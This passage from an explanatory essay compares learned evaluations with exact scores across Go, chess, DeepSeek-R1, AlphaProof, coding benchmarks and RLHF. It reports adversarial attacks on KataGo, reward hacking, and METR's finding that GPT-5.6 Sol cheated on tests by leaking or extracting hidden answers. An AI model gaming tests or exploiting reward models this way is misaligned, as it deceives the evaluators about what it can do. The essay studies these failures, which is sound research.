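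They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one, first by playing the policy network's highest-rated move and then by using a search of 400 simulations. The totals below cover 20.6 million positions from six types of four-piece endgame.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

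With search, the strong network made a mistake in about one position in 29,000, and it made none in three-piece endgames. Leela came much closer to perfect play here than the Nim program did, even though it had learned from whole games of chess rather than from these endgames specifically. More training also helped more than search, since the strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak one made with it.

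Mistakes were more frequent in rarer kinds of position. In endgames with a queen against a rook, the strong network without search went wrong in about 0.25% of all positions but in about 2% of the drawn ones, which make up 3.4% of the total. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate, they found higher error rates in the groups with fewer positions. We would expect this if a network learns common situations better than rare ones, but the researchers didn't measure how often each kind of position had appeared in training.

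*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, a later comparison by Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), used a different version of Leela and included a sample of five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.3% of winning positions and 1.1% of drawn ones. Its error rates were higher, at 3.4% and 3.6%, in the endgame of bishop and knight against pawn. Stockfish, a leading chess program with a much simpler network, had error rates of 4.3% and 7.5% in the same endgame. When both programs used a small search on a few of the four-piece endgames, they made far fewer mistakes.

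### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Go on a full board has no tablebase, but researchers can look for errors in KataGo by training another program to exploit them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), using a variant of AlphaZero's training method. Their program, the *adversary*, played every game against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

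A new adversary network would lose every game to a strong version of KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an older, weaker version and moved on to stronger versions and longer searches as its win rate rose.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. This depended on Tromp–Taylor scoring, under which a few of the adversary's stones inside KataGo's territory stopped that territory from counting. Human players would normally have agreed to remove those stones.

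This attack exploited a difference between two scoring rules more than any flaw in KataGo's play. Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. In its games, KataGo's stones form a ring around a group of the adversary's stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

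The second adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Most amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. Yet human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat KataGo consistently without help from a computer, and the same strategy works against several other superhuman Go programs. KataGo's self-play training had not corrected this weakness, although an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Every Go program must have some weaknesses, because perfect play is infeasible, but this one was surprisingly easy to find and easy for people to use.

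### Defences against the attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the resulting networks and two other defences.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. They then trained a separate adversary to see whether the defence worked against a new attack.

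| Version of KataGo | Attack | Simulations per move by KataGo | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Different attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The original adversary no longer won any games against the December 2023 network, so training on examples taught KataGo to defend against that particular attack. But a slightly different ring often beat it. The new ring attack in the last row took less than 5% as much computation to train as the version of KataGo it beat. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle, and an experienced player can quickly teach a novice how.

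In the second row's attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo makes an unnecessary move that gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule made illegal.

The third defence was to change the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might have explained why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may rarely explore these positions, but they have not tested this directly.

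These failures don't rule out a robust Go program. The attacks succeeded less often when the program searched much more before each move, and KataGo's training included very few ring positions. But the defenders had considerable advantages. Go has fixed rules and exact scores, the weakness was already known, and they could generate as many games as their computing power allowed.

### The cost of an inaccurate evaluation

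Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how accurate an evaluation has to be to guarantee good decisions. They consider an agent that collects rewards with a discount factor γ, in a world with finitely many situations. Let V*(s) be the value of situation s under the best possible policy, and let V̂(s) be the learned estimate. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε:

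|V*(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε for every situation s.

The agent acts *greedily*, which means that it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimate of what follows. Compared with the best policy, it then loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ).

To see why, take the situation in which the agent loses most, and call that loss L. The agent chose its action because the action's estimated value was at least as high as that of the best action. The estimate for the chosen action may be too high by up to γε, and the estimate for the best action too low by up to γε, so this choice loses at most 2γε. In the next situation the agent can lose at most L, or γL after discounting. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

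Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so values can be as high as 100. If the evaluation is never wrong by more than 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.98. If it can be wrong by 1, which is only 1% of the range, the bound is 198. That bound rules out nothing, because no policy could lose more than 100 here.

The result also assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly. If its reward estimates can be off by up to α, the bound increases by 2α/(1 − γ). In the example, an error of 0.01 in each reward adds another 2 to the bound. When the agent acts over a long period, small errors in the rewards can therefore matter as much as small errors in the evaluation.

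Singh and Yee's theorem covers a single agent in a world with fixed probabilities. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends this kind of analysis to minimax tasks, where the agent plans for the worst case. For a game that always ends in a win or a loss, a simpler argument is enough. The exact values are +1 and −1, so an estimate that is wrong by less than 1 everywhere always has the right sign, and a program could use it to play perfectly by looking one move ahead. The estimate has to stay within this seemingly generous margin in every position, including those with rings.

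### Average error and maximum error

Training and testing on self-play measure average error. Suppose an evaluation is exactly right except in one position in a million, where it calls a certain loss a certain win. Its average error is 0.000002, but ε is 2. Ordinary opponents will rarely reach the bad position, but an opponent who knows how can reach it in every game. The average error from self-play then can't be used to predict how often the program will lose.

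More self-play reduces a learned evaluation's average error but can't easily establish its maximum error. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹⁷² possible Go positions, so any test set contains a negligible fraction of them. An adversary looks for the positions that the test set misses, and training can lead a chat assistant to a reward model's errors in the same way.

Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can calculate ε, because that requires the optimal values, but they show how to bound it. In each situation, the estimate is compared with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted estimate of what follows. If δ is the largest difference, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). This is the consistency check from the previous section, but here it does limit how far the estimates can be from the true values, because the rewards are exact and γ is below 1.

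With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a δ of at most 0.0001. δ is also a maximum over all situations, so finding it exactly means checking every one. This is feasible for five-heap Nim, where a table of exact values is also feasible, but not for Go.

### How far search can repair errors

Search lets an agent act well with a less accurate evaluation. If the agent examines every possible sequence of n actions and applies the evaluation only at the end, discounting shrinks the errors and the bound becomes 2γⁿε/(1 − γ). In the example with an error of 1, looking 100 steps ahead reduces the bound from 198 to about 73. But even with only two actions at each step, the agent would have to examine 2¹⁰⁰ sequences.

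Real programs examine only a small selection of positions, and the network that makes the errors also guides the selection. Haque and colleagues describe endgames in which this selective search helped and others in which it did harm. In one position, Leela's policy network gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only draws than to the winning move. The value network gave 0.35 to the position after the winning move and 0.007 to the position after the drawing one, so a few simulations were enough to find the win.

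In another position, the policy network correctly preferred a winning pawn move, but the value network gave a higher estimate to a king move that draws. Every search of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move, so Leela would have done better without searching. With about 2,700 or more simulations, the search went deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela chose the pawn move.

Longer searches eventually corrected the endgame mistakes that Haque and colleagues examined in detail. This doesn't always happen in positions with more pieces. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela still missed after searching 60 million positions. Leela spent 92.5% of that search on the consequences of one wrong first move. A forced checkmate has an exact value whatever the learned evaluation is, but the program can only use that value if its search reaches the checkmate.

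KataGo also becomes harder to exploit when it searches more, but an adversary can train against the longer search. When Tseng and colleagues raised KataGo's search from 256 to 1,024 simulations per move, training the new ring attack to the same standard took just over four times as much computation. Most of the extra computation went into running KataGo's longer searches in the training games.

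## DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof: training on answers a program can check

A program can score some tasks in mathematics and coding, just as it can score a finished game of Go. If a mathematics problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare a proposed answer with the answer key. If the task is to write code, a program can run the code and check the output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a *large language model* that had learned to reason mainly from scores of this kind. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

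Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained the model of that name. *Nature* published the work that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The developers began with R1-Zero, an experimental version that started from a model that had only learned to predict text. Its reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

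On mathematics problems, the model had to write its final answer in a box, and a program scored the answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. On programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The developers also used multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to check whether a proof is correct.

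Programming contests often keep their test cases secret, so the developers had to make their own. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The developers threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest tests that exposed known incorrect solutions. The score is exact in the sense that a fixed rule produces it, but a faulty program can still pass if none of the tests triggers the fault.

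R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model's reasoning also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work, but answers that included checks were presumably correct more often.

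### Comparing each answer with its group

The training method is called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and a program scores all of them. The *advantage* of answer i is its reward r_i compared with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. Two further terms limit how much the model changes in a single update and how far it drifts from a reference version of itself.

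Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives the following figures.

| Correct answers | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
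|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none in the group |

A correct answer therefore has a larger effect when the model usually gets the question wrong. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This seriously limits training on hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 answers will contain no correct one. GRPO can only improve a model that already succeeds some of the time, and the developers credit the original model's ability to do so to the large amount of mathematics and code in its training data.

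### Training without a value network

The usual method before GRPO was *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which trains a separate value network, like AlphaGo's, alongside the model. The value network reads an unfinished answer and estimates the reward the finished answer will get.

Guo and colleagues had two reasons to drop the value network. A value network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also very hard to predict the reward from a partial answer when the only reward comes at the end. A model that reasons at length often tries something, notices a mistake and starts again, so a partial answer that looks hopeless may still lead to a correct one.

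The group's mean reward takes over part of the value network's role. It estimates the value of the question, which is the reward the current model can expect from it, just as the average of many playouts estimates the value of a Go position. But GRPO has no such estimate for a partly written answer, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens in a mistaken step that the model later corrected.

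Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO's results depended on a number λ, which controls the amount of bootstrapping, or how far training relies on the value network's estimates of later positions. With the default λ in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. After careful tuning, it did nearly as well.

With the default λ of 0.95, the final score gets only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its full weight in the advantage of a token 100 tokens before the end. Almost all of that token's training signal comes from differences between the network's estimates. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the network's estimate at that token, so the exact score reaches every token at full strength. PPO therefore did best when it used the learned estimate only for comparison with the exact score. This was a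 single comparison on one small model, and a better value network might have made λ = 0.95 work.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects value networks to return. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he points out that a model trained in the R1 style learns nothing from a long task until it has proposed a solution. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, if a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and concludes that it is unpromising, a value function could immediately make the model less likely to choose that approach in similar situations.

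When Patel raised the R1 developers' objection that unfinished reasoning is too hard to evaluate, Sutskever called it a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he also said that anything a developer can do with a value function is possible without one, only more slowly. So he and the R1 developers seem to disagree about efficiency. Efficiency may become decisive as tasks get longer, because a model that needs a week for each attempt gets only one score a week from each copy. Even then, training the value function would require scores from some finished attempts.

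### Where R1 used learned rewards

The developers were much less willing to replace the score itself. They didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit them, and because retraining the reward model to fix this takes a lot of computation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing what the designers wanted is called *reward hacking*.

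R1-Zero was good at mathematics and code, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general conversation, where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek therefore added two learned rewards when training the final R1. The first, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, estimated how helpful a response was. Another DeepSeek model had judged which response in each pair was better. The second, trained on 106,000 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", estimated whether a response was safe.

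The developers used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run they show, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. They trained R1-Zero on rule-based scores for 10,400 steps without a learned value estimate, but they could rely on a learned replacement for such scores in R1 for only a few hundred steps.

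The short stage with learned rewards still seems to have been worthwhile. R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 in the second stage, while its mathematics results changed little. But a language model also judges AlpacaEval, so part of the improvement may reflect preferences that this judge shares with the learned reward model.

Guo and colleagues also used a method between a rule and a learned judgment. When they collected 600,000 worked solutions for a later round of training, some of the answers were too varied for a simple matching rule. They gave a language model the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and asked whether the new answer was correct. The model can still make mistakes, but comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than working out the correct answer.

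### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

A program can check a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the formal language mathematicians use most. A Lean file states a theorem and its proof in precise notation, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses Lean roughly as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess.

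In AlphaProof, the position is a list of what remains to be proved, and a move is an instruction to Lean called a *tactic*. Suppose the theorem is that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The tactic for proof by induction replaces this goal with two others: 0 × 1 is even, and if n(n + 1) is even, then so is (n + 1)(n + 2). The first is immediate, and the second follows because the two products differ by 2(n + 1). When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

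In AlphaProof, a network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each position is, and a tree search uses both to choose what to try next. If a tactic produces several goals, AlphaProof has to prove them all, so one impossible goal makes the whole branch fail. The search therefore resembles a game in which an opponent can always choose the hardest goal.

AlphaProof keeps the learned evaluation that R1's developers dropped. A likely reason is that Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after each tactic, just as a Go board shows the whole position. R1's unfinished reasoning has no such summary, and any sentence in it may be contradicted by the next. AlphaProof's search also needs a way to choose between unfinished branches, while R1 writes one answer from beginning to end.

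A Go program can generate unlimited training games, but AlphaProof needs a supply of new theorems to prove. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of these must be variants or mistranslations of the same problem. This does little harm in training, because Lean can check a proof of a mistranslated statement just as accurately, and the system still gets practice.

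In 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest in the competition. The combined score was equivalent to a silver medal, although the comparison with human contestants is generous. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the developers as saying that the result took several days of computation, while contestants have nine hours in total.

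A proof that Lean accepts shows that the statement is true, but when a search finds no proof, the statement may be false or the proof may just be hard to find. The search for whole-number solutions to an equation has the same limitation.

### A formal statement and the problem it stands for

Lean also can't check that a formal statement means what its author intended. A well-known trap is that Lean's ordinary subtraction on whole numbers from 0 upwards stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who writes "if a − b = 0, then a = b" about such numbers probably means something true, but Lean's version is false when a = 3 and b = 5.

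Other mistakes make a problem too easy. If a translator writes assumptions that contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and a short proof that uses the contradiction will pass. Problems that ask for an answer can also be too easy. Suppose the problem is to find all primes p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. The answer is 3. If the formal version only asks for a set that contains exactly these primes, a system can answer with "the set of primes p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime". Lean will accept this because it is true, although it only restates the question and would earn no marks from the people who set the problem.

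People translated the six Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, which kept this risk low because so few statements are easy to check carefully. Checking 80 million that way is impossible, so a system that relied on automatic translation for its final answers would have an exact score for the proof but only an estimate of whether it had proved the right statement.

### Tests that fail correct programs and pass incorrect ones

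Software tests have the same weakness, and they are usually much less thorough than a proof. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from the histories of real software projects. To pass a task, a model must change the project's code so that it satisfies new tests for that change without breaking what already worked. OpenAI recommended the benchmark to other developers in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because models had increasingly seen an older benchmark's tasks during training. Over eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

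In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents examined each one in detail, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 faulty tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

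Some tests were too strict and failed working programs because they required details that the task description never mentioned. In other tasks, the description left out a requirement or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests were too lax and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers considered lax tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents considered them the main problem in 4.1%. This is the largest difference between the two reviews, and it is not surprising, since a test that wrongly passes a program leaves no failure to investigate.

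Between 23% and 25% of the benchmark's tasks had a main fault other than a lax test. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 76%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks with missing or misleading instructions. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, which is legitimate, or known the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

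OpenAI was auditing a test used to evaluate finished models, but R1's developers also trained on about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real projects, with unit tests as the reward. A faulty test does more damage in training than in evaluation. Suppose four of the eight programs in a group are correct, but the test accepts only the one that uses a particular function name. That program gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each, including the other three correct programs. The model learns to guess function names and to avoid whatever those three programs did. If the test is too lax, the model learns to write incomplete programs that pass.

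### Cheating on a time-horizon test

A model can also look for ways to pass a sound test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

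The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. The lowest figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The highest figure counts any trick that the scoring program fails to catch as a success. METR's conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its competitors is based on other benchmarks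 and the long-term trend.

AlphaGo could not cheat in this way, because it could only place a stone or pass. A coding agent works on a computer that may also hold the tests, the answers or the scoring program. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another OpenAI evaluation had tried to find out how the scorer worked. Developers can block each trick once they know about it, much as KataGo's developer trained the program against the known ring attack, but someone first has to notice that a passing score was undeserved.

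In his interview with Patel, Sutskever says he suspects that developers choose training tasks with the published benchmarks in mind. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and expects a second student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career. On this view, scores will exaggerate how useful a model is for ordinary work even if the tests are sound and nobody cheats. He offers this as a possible explanation for why models do so much better on evaluations than in the economy.

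### A learned verifier for written proofs

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't help much either. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and that many problems ask for a proof, not a number. They found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and were poor at noticing errors in them.

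Shao and colleagues therefore trained a language model as a *verifier*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a mostly sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors and gives its own score s′. If the mathematicians' score is s, its reward is

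1 − |s′ − s|.

If a proof deserves 0, this reward gives the verifier full marks for answering 0, even if the errors it lists don't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call *meta-verification*. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's reports on whether the errors were real and justified the score, and the developers trained another model to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the same model used in the reward, so the increase may partly reflect the verifier learning to write reports that this model rates highly, whether or not they are better.

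The developers then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. At first, a model that graded its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore asked for a proof and a self-assessment together. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment for 24%. If the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows.

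| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model does better to acknowledge that it cannot prove the theorem than to present a flawed proof as correct, and better still to fix any error it finds in its proof.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the developers automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the errors it reported were real. If enough of the reports giving a proof a low score passed these checks, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed none of the reported errors, it received a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels.

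Using the verifier's own judgments as labels is bootstrapping applied to the score itself. When AlphaGo Zero resigned a game, its own estimate also became the label, but DeepMind could check such estimates by playing some games to the end, where the rules determine the winner. Shao and colleagues report that their automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but those checks relied on human readers, who can miss the same subtle errors as the verifier.

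For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then used the best proofs and the criticisms to write new ones. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 reviews, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

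These results are good evidence that the verifier is useful, because people graded the proofs independently. The comparison with other companies' models on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs, and DeepSeek had trained its model to satisfy that verifier.

Passing 64 reviews may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because the same model wrote the proofs and the reviews. If the reviews were independent and each had a one in two chance of missing an error, the chance that all 64 missed it would be about 5 in 10²⁰. But if the model has learned a theorem incorrectly, it may misuse the theorem in a proof and then approve the mistake 64 times. Both players in KataGo's self-play games similarly shared the failure to defend rings.

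### Rubrics and unformalised mathematics

DeepSeek's verifier works from a *rubric*, a written list of grading criteria. Developers can also use rubrics as rewards in fields without proofs. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the most dangerous possible cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for avoiding jargon. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets the first and third gets 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

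Splitting the judgment this way makes each part easier and shows a developer why an answer got its score. The addition is exact, but the language model can be wrong about whether the answer meets a criterion. The rubric can also leave something out. If nobody thought to include a criterion about doses, an answer that meets all three criteria but recommends a harmful dose of a drug would get full marks. The developer can add that criterion, but only after somebody notices the harmful answer.

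A mathematical result with a formal proof does not need a learned grader. Some results in the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 have formal proofs, and others do not. For a result with a formal proof, a mathematician mainly has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim in the manuscript. For the others, someone still has to read the whole argument or trust a verifier that learned from people who read such arguments.

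## Chat assistants: training on predicted human approval

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to tell a friend that their novel is dull. People can often tell which of two answers is better, but nobody has written down the rule they use, so the utility is unspecified and no program can compute it. Having a person judge every answer during training would take far too long. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how a person would rate an answer, and then train the assistant to write answers with high predicted ratings. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

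AlphaGo's value network predicted the result of a game, which the rules of Go determine when the game ends. No such rule scores a chat assistant's finished answer, so training uses the reward model's prediction of human approval as the score.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the real reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A network learned to give each moment a reward that would explain these choices. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

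P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Suppose the totals are 2.0 for clip 1 and 0.5 for clip 2. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. Training reduces −log P for the choice the person made. This is 0.20 for clip 1 and 1.70 for clip 2, so a choice that the network gave a low probability changes the network more.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Elo ratings work the same way, and a lead of 230 Elo points corresponds to a difference of 1.32 here. For a chat assistant, people usually compare two answers to the same question. Their choices can show that one poem is better than another, but not whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good recipe.

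People also make careless mistakes, even when the right choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random, so the predicted probability never went below 5% or above 95%. With this correction, a wrong click on a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 10 adds about 3 to the training loss instead of about 10.

Agents learned most of the tasks with between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. The contractors kept judging new clips while the agent trained, which turned out to be important.

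Developers of chat assistants apply the same formula to whole answers. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Developers can then train the assistant on these numbers with reinforcement learning, often using PPO. A simpler method is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original assistant π₀. The new assistant π maximises

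E[predicted reward] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new assistant's answers y. If the original assistant gave a certain answer 1% of the time and the new one always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to its original behaviour.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, write that essentially the same approach is typical today. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly to fit the comparisons, but they still learn what people prefer from a limited number of choices. Developers can also combine these methods with rule-based scores, as DeepSeek did for R1.

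### Learned reward and learned value

A chat assistant trained with PPO uses two learned functions, which are easy to confuse.

| System | Score for a finished outcome | Estimate for an unfinished one |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules of Go | Value network |
| DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics | Answer checker | None |
| Chat assistant trained with PPO | Reward model | Value network |

When an answer is finished, the reward model's score shows how accurate the value network's estimates were, but nothing in this process corrects the reward model. If the reward model overrates flattery, a perfect value network will predict high scores for flattering answers, and only further human judgments can reveal the mistake.

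Even people's comparisons can reflect both reward and value. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers how the same training loss can fit either a reward function or the *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best available one, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Suppose a robot collects a coin and enters a dead end in one clip, and collects nothing but turns towards the exit in another. A person who counts coins will choose the first clip, while a person who thinks ahead will choose the second. Developers who assume that everyone counts coins will misinterpret what the network has learned.

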